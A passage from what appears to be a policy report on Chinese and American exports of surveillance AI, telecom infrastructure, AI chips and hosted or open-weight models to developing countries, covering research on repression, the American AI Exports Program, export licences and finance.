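Here "trade" is 1 if an exporter sells a given technology to a given country and 0 if it does not. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. For exporters other than China, β₂ is −0.356, so a link in surveillance AI was about 36 percentage points less likely than a link in another advanced product. For China the difference is β₂ + β₃, or −0.356 + 0.474, so a surveillance AI link was about 12 points more likely. The exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because the comparison combines company announcements with customs data.

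The researchers then divided buyers by their Polity score, a widely used rating of political systems. They report that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI relative to other advanced technology. After adjusting for economic size, they found that autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 points less likely to import other advanced products, but almost as likely to import surveillance AI. Mature democracies still bought more surveillance AI, averaging 18.2 deals each from all suppliers, compared with 8.5 for the others.

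The evidence on China's own customers is clearer. Autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to have a Chinese surveillance AI deal, again relative to other advanced products. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 42 points. The same estimate for American exports was close to zero. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had banned some sales to governments or police, but the pattern for China was similar in deals made before the first of these bans in 2018.

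Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, and adding aid to the model barely changed the 22-point difference. This is evidence against the idea that China gives aid first and recipients then accept Chinese surveillance as part of the relationship. The Carters, however, found that recipients of Chinese aid were more likely to contract with Huawei. Aid may help a company sell telephone networks but have little effect on the market for facial recognition.

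Studies also disagree about whether autocracies are more likely to adopt Chinese technology. Greitens found little correlation between a country's level of democracy and its adoption of Chinese police platforms, and the Carters found that autocracies were not more likely to receive Huawei projects. These studies count different products and make different comparisons. A telephone network is useful to almost any poor country, so a preference among autocracies may appear only for more specialised technology, and only when researchers account for a country's other purchases.

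### What happened after the purchase

The timing of purchases suggests that some governments buy surveillance AI in response to unrest. Beraja and colleagues measured political unrest from news reports and found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the probability of a deal that year, or up to 10 points with more controls. Purchases did not rise before the unrest. The same countries did not buy more American surveillance AI in those years, and mature democracies did not show the same pattern.

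These estimates are barely statistically significant, and the measure of unrest is broad, covering "disapproval" and "demands" as well as protests and violence. But imports of Chinese arms rose in a similar pattern, while Chinese infrastructure investment did not. The purchases look like attempts by governments under pressure to acquire tools of control.

The effect of surveillance exports on elections is harder to establish. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections between the mid-2000s and about 2020. The association is large: a difference of one standard deviation in imports was associated with a fall of 0.56 on an index with a standard deviation of about 0.6 among such countries. Beraja and colleagues suggest that purchases and weaker elections "may be joint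 outcomes" of a government's move towards greater control, and do not interpret the association as an effect of the technology. The estimate for American exports to such countries was slightly larger, at 0.67, though less precise. If the technology helps weaken elections, its country of origin may matter less than the government using it.

One of 21 heavier importers made the transition to consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 lighter importers. With so few cases, the difference would disappear if two or three countries had the opposite outcome.

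The Carters come closer to a causal test of whether Huawei projects were followed by more digital repression, such as internet shutdowns, blocked websites, social media monitoring and arrests for online activity. They used generalised synthetic control, which combines countries without Huawei projects into an artificial comparison country that matches a recipient's earlier record. The estimated effect is the difference between the recipient and the comparison country after the project arrives. The method allows for staggered starts, since contracts began in different years and took time to implement.

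They found that Huawei projects increased digital repression in autocracies but had no systematic effect in democracies. They attribute the difference to courts, legislatures, journalists and civil society, which can stop or expose abuse in a democracy, while an autocrat faces fewer obstacles. Democracies with weakened institutions were a partial exception. These governments seemed more likely to shut down the internet or monitor the media, but unlikely to use Huawei equipment to block websites or arrest people.

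The finding depends on how well the comparison countries show what would have happened without Huawei. Matching countries on their past does not help if something new causes both the contract and the repression. Beraja and colleagues' results suggest that unrest might do this, by leading a government to buy technology and crack down in the same year. The delay before a project starts working reduces this problem somewhat, because repression that rises only after the equipment is running is harder to attribute to the earlier unrest.

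In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. If the report is right, Huawei aided political surveillance directly through its technical support, as well as by supplying equipment.

Together, the studies provide reasonable evidence that Chinese technology helped some autocracies do more of what they already wanted to do, similar to the amplifying effect Caskey proposed for Chinese loans. The studies measured purchases, repression and elections, but not whether recipients adopted Chinese rules for the internet, so the claim that China exports its regulatory model along with its technology needs other evidence.

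More recent research has looked beyond equipment. The Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (July 2025) announced a report by Greitens, Rana Siu Inboden and Adam Klein on surveillance exports and other Chinese methods of political control. In June 2026 Greitens and a co-author counted at least 205 police and security agreements that China had signed with more than 74 countries since 2006. These agreements make it harder to isolate the effects of technology, since a government with Chinese cameras may also be getting advice from Chinese police.

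### Local demand and other sellers

Greitens argues that local demand explains much of the spread of Chinese platforms. Countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt them, as were countries of strategic importance to China. Officials in Kenya, Ecuador and Myanmar said they wanted to reduce crime and attract investment. City or regional officials often make the decision and may have little interest in the rivalry between China and the United States. An Atlantic Council paper on Kenya, South Africa and Uganda likewise emphasises African governments' own efforts to obtain the systems.

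Such statements need care, because a government that wants to watch its opponents will also say it wants to fight crime. Greitens points out that a government can have both aims, since the same system may catch thieves and track activists. In 2020 there was hardly any rigorous evidence that the systems reduced crime outside China, but a mayor's belief that they did could still explain the purchase.

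Domestic rules sometimes changed surveillance projects. After people in Malta objected to facial recognition, the project's director said Huawei would not operate the equipment and the data would stay in the country. In Serbia, campaigners used the country's data protection law to challenge Huawei's cameras in Belgrade. In these cases, public opposition and existing law put pressure on the projects, the opposite of what people who fear Chinese influence would expect.

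Western companies sell similar tools. German firms made 124 "smart city" deals in Beraja and colleagues' data, second only to China's 158. An Israeli company supplied data analysis to Brazil's federal police, an American company announced a surveillance deal with Kuwait, and IBM reportedly had smart-city projects in three Philippine cities. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Don't blame China for the rise of digital authoritarianism in Africa* (2021) and Lowy Institute's *Digital authoritarianism not just a China problem* both argue that such exports are not a uniquely Chinese problem, and the number of deals supports them. Chinese suppliers differ, however, in which governments they sell to and in how willing state banks are to finance the sale. Some of these governments could have bought from someone else if China had sold nothing, so the effect of Chinese supply is smaller than that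 of the technology itself.

### The campaign against Huawei

From 2018 the United States urged other governments to keep Huawei out of their fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, arguing that China could use the equipment to spy or to disrupt communications. In 2020 the State Department made this effort part of the Clean Network, a programme that asked governments and companies to exclude Chinese suppliers from mobile networks, cloud services, app stores and undersea cables. By the end of that year the department counted more than 50 participating countries, many in Europe.

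Results in developing countries were mixed. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, defended Huawei in 2019 after the country's mobile operators warned that American restrictions threatened their 5G plans. Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, said his country would use as much Huawei technology as possible. Malaysia did not ban Huawei, but two years later a state company chose Ericsson, a Swedish supplier, after a competitive tender. Brazil endorsed the Clean Network's principles in November 2020 but did not exclude Huawei from supplying the commercial networks in its 5G auction a year later. It set stricter requirements for a separate government network.

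India kept Chinese suppliers out of its 5G trials in 2021, after a deadly border clash with China, and Vietnam's largest operator avoided Huawei in 5G before the Clean Network existed. Both countries have territorial disputes with China and had their own reasons to distrust Chinese equipment. Crediting American persuasion for their decisions would repeat the mistake of crediting Leland with every African telecom reform.

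Cost was a large part of the difficulty. No American company sold a complete mobile network, so the United States was asking governments to buy from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung, often at a higher price and with less generous credit. Where Huawei had built the older network, a ban could also mean replacing equipment that still worked. American regulators estimated that removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from the networks of small carriers in the United States would cost about $5 billion. A poor country whose operators relied on Huawei faced a similar bill with a much smaller budget.

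The security argument was also less persuasive abroad. Greitens noted that the United States did not publish evidence of how often it had seen Huawei use hidden access. The best-known allegation in Africa concerned the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had paid for. *Le Monde* reported in 2018 that the building's Huawei systems had been secretly sending data to Shanghai since 2012, which China denied. MERICS's *African networks, smartphones* reports that the African Union quickly installed non-Chinese systems, but technology cooperation between China and African countries continued. The risk could be serious enough to replace the systems in one building and still seem acceptable in exchange for a cheap national network.

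The United States did offer some help with regulation. USAID's *Promoting American Approaches to ICT Policy and Regulation* (2020), a factsheet for a programme known as ProICT, lists consultants who would work with governments for six to twelve months. The programme's stated aim was to advance "American telecom regulatory models" and to align countries with the Prague Proposals, which are non-binding recommendations on 5G security. Initial funding covered only a few projects in the Indo-Pacific. An adviser could help a ministry write a security rule but could not pay for the equipment needed to comply with it.

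The United States came closer to matching the Chinese offer in January 2021, when its International Development Finance Corporation signed a multibillion-dollar financing framework with Ecuador. Press reports linked the deal to the repayment of Chinese debt and to Ecuador's participation in the Clean Network. This was conditional financing on a much larger scale than the Leland Initiative, and it came in the last days of the first Trump administration, after a campaign that had relied mostly on warnings.

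### What carries over to AI

The results on facial recognition apply most directly to AI capacity building, because facial recognition is AI. A government facing protests may want software that can read millions of messages for the same reason it wanted cameras. If the Carters are right, the effect will depend heavily on whether courts, journalists and legislators can restrain how the government uses the software. The same system could increase repression in one country and leave policing much as it was in another.

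Leland's small, specific offer helped where officials already wanted the reform and lacked equipment or expertise, and the same probably also holds for AI. A supplier could help a ministry that wants to test models before using them but has nobody who knows how. The same offer would be unlikely to persuade a government that sees testing as an obstacle to development.

The evidence on lock-in applies less well to AI. Replacing a mobile network means buying new radios and sending engineers to thousands of masts. An office that uses a language model for translation may be able to switch by connecting its software to another model, checking the results and adjusting its instructions. Switching gets harder once the office has trained the model on its own records, and a full-stack package brings back much of the lock-in seen in telecoms. Telecom studies are therefore a better guide to lock-in from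 a national AI data centre than from a chatbot subscription.

A supplier's withdrawal is a greater risk with a hosted model than with a telephone network, which can usually run for some time after its supplier leaves. Leland's partners, for example, kept their gateways. A ministry may be able to replace a hosted model cheaply over six months and still be badly exposed to losing it overnight. Keeping a second model ready would reduce that risk and cost far less than a second telephone network.

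Language models also give their developers a kind of influence for which telecom exports offer little precedent. Because a model writes answers instead of only carrying messages between people, as a mobile network does, its developer's choices about politics, safety and acceptable speech can affect what officials and citizens read, even if no law changes and the government never uses the model for surveillance.

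## Computing power, finance and the conditions attached

Computing power is the part of an AI offer that most resembles the telephone networks of earlier decades. A data centre is expensive, cannot be moved, and usually needs outside financing. It also needs chips, and the most capable come from American companies, which need their government's permission for many exports. The United States can therefore attach conditions when it promotes or finances a sale, and again when it licenses the chips. China can attach conditions to its loans, but it has far fewer advanced chips to offer.

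### How an American package qualifies

The American AI Exports Program began with President Trump's July 2025 order, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to call for proposals. The call opened on 1 April 2026, more than eight months after the order. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. Under the terms Commerce published in the Federal Register (2026), a consortium of companies applies to offer a full-stack package. If Commerce selects the package, it joins a "menu" that American officials show to foreign governments and companies.

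Every package has to cover five layers:

1. AI hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, networking and cloud services.
2. Systems for collecting, preparing and labelling data.
3. AI models.
4. Security for the models and systems.
5. Applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, agriculture or government administration.

A buyer can take only some of the layers. Because cloud services count towards the first layer, a consortium can qualify without building anything in the buyer's country, and a government could buy a complete American package without gaining a data centre of its own.

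An "anchor member" leads each consortium. It must be an American company with no foreign parent and with experience selling abroad. The biggest supplier in each layer, by value, must also belong to the consortium.

For hardware, Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States. American inputs, assembly and related services count towards the total, but an American brand is not enough. Nvidia designs its chips in California and has most of them made in Taiwan, so whether a rack of Nvidia servers passes may depend on how much of the design work counts as an American input. Commerce can still select a package that misses the threshold and reject one that meets it. The threshold is meant to support American manufacturing and does not measure whether a system is safe.

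The rules on Chinese participation are stricter. No member, subcontractor or local partner may have its main place of business in a "country of concern" or have an owner from one. According to the law firm Pillsbury, these countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Maduro-era Venezuela. The Pakistani mobile operator Zong, for example, could not be the local partner because it belongs to China Mobile. Some Chinese components could still end up in the hardware layer, where Commerce asks consortia to disclose products from such companies.

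Under a separate rule for models, the owner must be at least 51% American, though a foreign open-weight model can qualify if an American company deploys, secures and supports it. A consortium could therefore include an open-weight model from a French company, but not one from DeepSeek or Alibaba, even if an American company had adapted the model and ran it on American servers. Commerce bases this exclusion on the developer's nationality, regardless of how the particular model performs in safety tests.

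In exceptional cases, Commerce allows a foreign "national champion" to be the main hardware supplier or provide the models, but only in a package for its own country. A Nigerian company could in principle supply the model for a package sold to Nigeria, but not for one sold to Ghana. This exception is most useful to countries that already have a strong AI company, such as India. It does nothing for a country without one, and little for a developing country that hopes to build a regional supplier.

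These conditions all apply to sellers. In the call, Commerce did not ask a buyer's government to ban Chinese equipment, pass a law or take a position on AI governance. A ministry could buy American cloud services under the programme and separately run a Chinese model.

The conditions closest to safety concern cybersecurity. A consortium has to describe how it will protect privacy and secure its systems. Commerce then considers how well the package fits American standards, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or comparable standards suited to the market. These measures could help a ministry keep intruders out of its tax records, but Commerce did not require incident reporting, human oversight of decisions, or tests of whether a model gives dangerous advice or behaves unreliably. Training and capacity building were optional in a proposal,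 so a consortium could qualify without teaching anyone in the buyer's country to use or regulate AI.

### From 78 applications to 33 packages

The application window closed on 30 June 2026, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications. Under the published timetable, a proposal that was complete when submitted should have had an answer by about mid-September. Commerce named the first selections on 16 November, after the scheme had been renamed the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence").

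Commerce chose 33 consortia. They have only 19 anchor companies between them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). There is no limit on the number of packages, and rejected groups can apply again.

Salesforce, an American business software company, leads one of the 33 consortia. According to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), its package runs on Salesforce's own cloud system and powers AI agents with a mix of Salesforce's and other companies' models. The company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so a foreign ministry could presumably have bought much of the package before November.

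A selected package is eligible for several kinds of help "when in the U.S. interest". Officials may introduce the consortium to foreign governments, give its export licence applications priority, and refer it to federal lenders ahead of others. Selection does not guarantee a licence, a loan, official support for a particular bid or a customer. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* web page promised "priority access to federal financing", but the notice gives companies priority in referrals to lenders, and each lender still applies its own legal limits and credit standards.

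Applicants had to name at least one target country or regional bloc but did not need a buyer, so the 33 selections should not be counted as exports. The selections also give little indication of which developing countries might benefit. Commerce named no priority countries in its call and can select a package for any foreign market. Developing countries are therefore eligible, but Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) pointed out that the first project Commerce marketed under the programme was a data centre in South Korea.

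Commerce set 30 November as the opening date for a second route, for consortia that form around a specific deal. They need to supply only the layers the deal requires. This would suit a government that wants cheap computing time and already has its own software. It should also make the programme easier to judge, because each application will involve a specific opportunity in an identifiable country.

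### Who would pay

The Exports Program directs companies to agencies that already finance exports and development. It does not have a large fund of its own for foreign buyers.

The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) invests in private projects, mainly in developing countries. It can lend, buy shares and insure investors against political risks such as expropriation. In December 2025 Congress raised the limit on its total commitments from $60 billion to $205 billion. That limit covers every sector, so AI projects have to compete with mines, hospitals and other projects for a share.

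The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees their loans. It exists to support American jobs, so the amount it can lend depends heavily on how much of a product is American. Its authority expires on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. On 30 November, Stanley's *Reauthorizing EXIM to Build Jobs in the United States and Africa* (2026) still presented renewal as a chance to increase American trade and investment with African countries. If the authority lapsed, EXIM could manage its existing loans but not make new ones, so priority in a referral to EXIM would be worth very little. A smaller agency, the US Trade and Development Agency, pays for feasibility studies.

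The US government has also announced a fund at the World Bank to help countries adopt AI. Other parts of its offer include the Tech Prosperity Corps, for training, and the AI Agent Standards Initiative, for technical standards. A World Bank fund may be an awkward way to promote American packages, because the Bank's normal procurement rules let companies from any member country bid. Under those rules, a government could use the fund to pay Huawei. The United States might secure narrower rules, but the fund would then look more like export credit to borrowers.

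For a poor country, the terms of the finance may matter more than the technology. A company will charge a risky customer a high price or not sell at all, however good its chips are. DFC insurance or an EXIM guarantee moves some of that risk to the American taxpayer. This support is the part of the programme most likely to affect whether a data centre gets built, and Commerce left decisions about it to other agencies.

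### Whether the deals would have happened anyway

The main criticism of the programme is that it will take credit for sales that American companies would have made anyway. Just Security made this argument in June, before any selections. Companies choose the markets and assemble the packages, and they will prefer familiar customers who can pay. Commerce then promotes the result. Just Security wanted Commerce to publish a list of priority markets, ask each company what was blocking its deal, and help only where government support would remove the obstacle. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a US think tank, had already recommended using public money for strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver.

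Just Security slightly overstates how little guidance Commerce gave. According to the notice, a proposal generally has a stronger case if the buyer is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern, and if American engagement could affect the choice. That is close to the test the critics want, but it has no threshold or required form of evidence, and a proposal can succeed without meeting it.

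The government's case is about the longer term. William Kimmitt, the official in charge of the programme, argued in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that "America's continued global leadership in AI depends on our ability to export our AI". In another Department of Commerce release, he said the aim was for the next generation of AI infrastructure to rest on American "technology, standards, and values". On this view, a sale that would have happened anyway may still be worth promoting if official support makes it larger, faster or harder for a Chinese company to displace. Packages may also help governments that lack the staff to choose and combine five layers themselves.

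Supporters outside the government go further. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* predicts that American "usage and development standards" will spread abroad with the technology. The telecom record gives little reason to expect this to happen automatically. Ethiopia took American internet equipment under the Leland Initiative and kept its state telecom monopoly for more than two decades. American cybersecurity practices may well spread with an American package because the seller installs them, but an American approach to AI law would have to spread some other way.

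Neither side can remove two obstacles to these deals. The deals most in need of public support are also the most likely to fail commercially, as Just Security concedes. Governments choosing between American and Chinese technology also often want to avoid depending on either, so an official American package may put them off. In an early example, France hosted its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud, faced years of controversy over possible American access to the data, and eventually chose a domestic provider. A full-stack package makes a customer less likely to switch to a Chinese company later, which benefits Washington but gives the customer a reason to hesitate.

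The selection of Microsoft, IBM and other companies with large foreign businesses fits the criticism but does not prove it, since those companies might use the programme to enter markets they had avoided. The useful evidence will come from individual deals, which can show whether talks had begun before the company applied and whether a loan or a faster licence removed a real obstacle.

### Export licences as conditions

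A company may need a US licence to export advanced AI chips, and the government can attach conditions to the licence. Licensing gives the government more control than the Exports Program does, because buyers can ignore an American package they dislike but have no comparable source for Nvidia's best chips.

The Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, its last week in office, setting worldwide rules for advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies would face almost no limits, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, would remain largely shut out. Nearly all other countries, including India, Brazil, Indonesia and all of Africa's larger economies, fell in between. Most of these countries had a basic limit of about 50,000 of the advanced chips then on sale, although data-centre operators that met American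 security standards could get more. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the limit.

According to the White House's fact sheet, a government could double its basic limit to about 100,000 chips by signing an agreement with the United States on AI development and use, export controls, energy and technology security. This was the closest the United States came to openly offering chips in exchange for AI governance commitments.

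The bargain probably would not have persuaded many poor countries. The African company Cassava Technologies announced plans in 2025 for about 12,000 Nvidia chips across five African countries. A government with no prospect of using 50,000 chips has no reason to change its policies for another 50,000. The offer would have meant much more to India or Malaysia.

The Trump administration announced the framework's repeal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rules would have burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. No government had to decide whether to sign an agreement for more chips, so there is no evidence of whether the bargain would have worked.

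Individual deals replaced it. In November 2025 Commerce authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A year later it made a much larger agreement with Qatar. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), it will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies run there. These are ceilings on future exports, and the chips still have to be bought, shipped and installed.

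Qatar is one of the world's richest countries per person. Its chip deal followed a 2025 economic partnership that the US government values at $1.2 trillion or more, including direct investment in the United States. Low-income countries have nothing similar to offer. The 2025 framework at least gave every country in the middle group a published allowance, while the present system favours governments with money and access to the president.

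The conditions on the Qatari chips cover physical security, remote access and "Know Your Customer" checks, which require an operator to find out who is using its computers. The main purpose is to keep China from obtaining the chips or renting time on them. The conditions could also serve safety more directly, because an operator that knows its customers is more likely to notice one preparing a large cyberattack or training a dangerous model. This benefit depends on whom the operator tells and what it looks for, since an operator that screens only for Chinese customers would miss dangerous ones from elsewhere.

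A rule in force since 19 November 2026 extends US control over who can rent advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before the rule, Chinese companies could legally use Nvidia chips in many foreign data centres without importing any. For example, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips, in a deal worth about $100 million, for a Shanghai company to use.

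A rule that excludes Chinese customers can affect whether a data centre in a developing country is viable. A large Chinese customer might have filled most of the building and paid most of the loan, leaving spare capacity for local universities and start-ups. Without that customer, the operator has to find others or build something smaller. Local users may then lose access as a side effect of excluding a rival.

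American pressure over chips has already contributed to a new rule in at least one developing country. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told the *Financial Times* that the United States had asked his government to track shipments of advanced Nvidia chips. In July, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice. The timing and content point to American influence, since a rule that singles out American chips is hard to explain otherwise. Malaysia also had its own reasons to satisfy Washington, because its data-centre industry depends on Nvidia. The rule protects American export controls but does nothing to make an AI system in a Malaysian hospital or police station safer.

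### Chinese clouds, chips and credit

Chinese companies offer computing power mainly by opening cloud regions, groups of data centres that serve a particular area. Huawei opened one in Cairo in May 2024 and promised to invest $300 million there over five years. Alibaba opened its first data centre in Mexico in February 2025, then announced its first in Brazil that September. It also promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, though that sum covers its whole business and most of its customers are in China.

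Chinese lenders have also paid for national data centres, usually with Huawei as the contractor. Kenya signed a contract worth about $173 million with Huawei in 2019 for a data centre and smart-city systems at Konza, a planned technology city near Nairobi. In 2021 Senegal opened a national data centre costing about €70 million, with Huawei equipment and a Chinese loan. These centres hold government data, but they date from before the current demand for AI chips, and storing a ministry's files takes much less powerful equipment than training a large model.

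President Macky Sall ordered the Senegalese state to move its data from foreign servers to the new centre. His government had its own reasons for wanting its records at home, but the move would have been impractical without somewhere to put them, so the loan probably helped it afford what it already wanted. An observer could still count the order as Chinese influence, because China's government favours national control over data.

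At the 2024 China-Africa summit, President Xi Jinping pledged 360 billion yuan (about $51 billion) to African countries over three years, including 210 billion yuan in credit. The plans included 20 digital demonstration projects. Like the DFC's limit, the total covers every sector, so only part of it will go to digital projects.

Long loans suit AI hardware less well than they suited telephone networks. Suppose a government borrows $100 million for AI servers at 2% interest over 20 years, terms similar to those of many Chinese concessional loans. It repays about $6.1 million a year. After six years it still owes about $74 million, and newer chips will probably have made the servers uncompetitive. The government then has to borrow again or fall behind. The original lender is an obvious choice, and a second loan would let it set new conditions.

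A shortage of chips limits the Chinese offer more than a shortage of money. Since October 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed an American licence to obtain advanced American chips for their data centres in any country. A new Alibaba or Huawei cloud region abroad therefore has to rely on older chips, Chinese chips or someone else's computers. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. Huawei's output may have grown since, but the American ceiling on chips for Qatar alone is higher than that estimate.

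Announced AI projects are not always delivered, and a list of Chinese projects compiled from headlines may include some that the host government no longer backs. In May 2025, for example, Malaysia's deputy communications minister said the country would have 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in use by 2026, as part of a national AI system. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

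The United States also directly discourages the use of Chinese chips. Days before the Malaysian announcement, Commerce warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips could be breaking American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. Its first statement applied the warning to use "anywhere in the world", a phrase it later removed. A government that accepts Ascend servers therefore takes on a legal risk under American law, even if no American company is involved in the project. CNAS recommends restricting supply too, through tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, partly to limit China's ability to compete in third countries.

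Just Security expects China to make up for weaker chips by combining them with other infrastructure and state finance, as it did in telecoms. This could work well for a government that wants to run a modest model for translation or farm advice, which does not require Nvidia's latest chips, but much less well for one that hopes to train a leading model. Modest uses are the realistic ones for most low-income countries, so China's disadvantage in chips matters less there than the global figures suggest.

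Chinese state loans usually require a Chinese contractor, which excludes rivals just as the American rules do. American chip rules can reach further, because they can also determine which customers the operator may serve after the facility opens. However, the American security conditions are at least partly public, while many Chinese contracts are confidential, which makes it hard for a legislature to object to their terms.

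Some private deals have excluded Chinese suppliers more completely than anything in the Exports Program. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the Emirati company agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The American and Emirati governments backed the arrangement. In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a plan for a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. They signed a letter of intent with Kenya, which is a much weaker commitment than a construction contract. Kenya had not negotiated the terms between Microsoft and G42, but those terms would affect which equipment its government could use in the data centre.

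### The UN fund and regional projects

A fund that belonged to neither side could let governments avoid some of these conditions. Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set a $3 billion target for the proposed Global Fund at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The fund would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. It was still a proposal in July 2026, and UN members do not have to contribute. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so most of the fundraising will fall to his successor.

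Although the sum is large for a UN technology programme, it is small for a computing programme. At the price Indosat reportedly paid, $3 billion would buy about 69,000 advanced chips with their servers. If these were divided evenly among the more than 150 countries without a data centre suited to advanced AI, each would get fewer than 460, with no money left for electricity, buildings or staff. The money would go further if it were spent on renting time on shared computers or concentrated in a few regional centres, though governments would have to agree on where to put the centres.

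A UN fund would have less reason than Washington or Beijing to exclude particular suppliers. It would also have less power to impose safety conditions, since its members disagree about what those should be. Donors might still earmark their contributions for certain countries or companies. The fund's manager would also need an American licence, or an American cloud provider, to give researchers access to the most advanced chips.

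Cassava, an African company, planned to install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and then expand to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. African researchers could then rent computing time from it and keep their data on the continent. In April 2025, governments at a summit in Kigali proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would combine public, private and charitable money. That November, the United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. Neither figure measures computing power that anyone can use yet. The Kigali fund is an ambition for the whole continent, while the Emirati money is a commitment by a single government that can afford to honour it.

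India instead subsidises domestic access to more than 38,000 AI chips owned by private companies, so that researchers and start-ups can rent them for less than a dollar an hour. The government avoids buying hardware that will soon be outdated, and it can choose which users to subsidise and on what terms. Smaller countries could pool their demand and try something similar. Most of the chips would still be American, so a regional operator would need to satisfy the US government about its customers before it could meet any safety rules of its own.

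## What a supplied AI model brings with it

A government that adopts an AI model also adopts its developer's decisions about which requests to refuse, how to describe disputed events and which languages to handle well. How far the government can change those decisions depends more on whether the model is open-weight or hosted than on the country the model comes from.

### Two routes into a public service

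Sunflower, a language model for Uganda, took the first route. It is built on Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Alibaba trained Qwen3 partly on examples of what to answer and what to refuse, then published the weights under a permissive licence. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, downloaded them, trained the model further on text in Ugandan languages and released the result in October 2025. Sunbird can change what its copy refuses to answer, deliberately or by accident. Alibaba can't see how anyone uses that copy, change it or take it back.

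Suppose a ministry uses Sunflower to run an advice line for farmers. If the ministry runs the model on its own machines, the farmers' questions stay on those machines. If it rents servers from a foreign cloud company, that company holds the data and could end the contract, but the ministry could move the same weights to another host. Updates are up to Sunbird and the ministry. When Alibaba corrects a fault in a later version of Qwen, Sunflower keeps the fault until Sunbird rebuilds the model.

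Rwanda is trying the hosted route. In February 2026 its government signed a three-year memorandum with the American company Anthropic to bring AI into education, health and public administration, according to The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence*. Suppose the health ministry builds an assistant for nurses on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic decides what the assistant refuses, partly through training and partly through classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. The ministry can add its own instructions but can't switch off the classifiers.

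The nurses' questions go to servers run by Anthropic or a cloud partner. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. It can fix a fault for all its customers at once, perhaps before the ministry has noticed it. It can also make the model stricter or withdraw it without asking the ministry.

Someone who uses DeepSeek's app is also using a hosted model. Their questions go to DeepSeek's servers in China, and DeepSeek has the same powers over the service that Anthropic has over Claude.

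An American open-weight model gives a ministry much the same independence as Qwen3, except for its licence. Google's terms for Gemma 3, for example, prohibit certain uses and require anyone who redistributes the model to include the same prohibitions. An American company's rules can therefore apply to a model on a ministry's own computers, although Google would find it hard to check compliance. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) advise American companies to use permissive licences to counter Chinese influence. If companies took that advice, they would give up some of the few explicit rules that come with a downloaded model.

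### Who uses which models

Most people who use a chatbot use an American one. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) estimates visits from 135 countries to the websites of major chatbot services, seven American and thirteen Chinese. The Chinese share rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but by August 2025 American services again had about 93% of visits. Chinese services had passed 10% in 30 countries and 20% in 11, with the largest gains in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, points out that the estimates leave out organisations running downloaded models.

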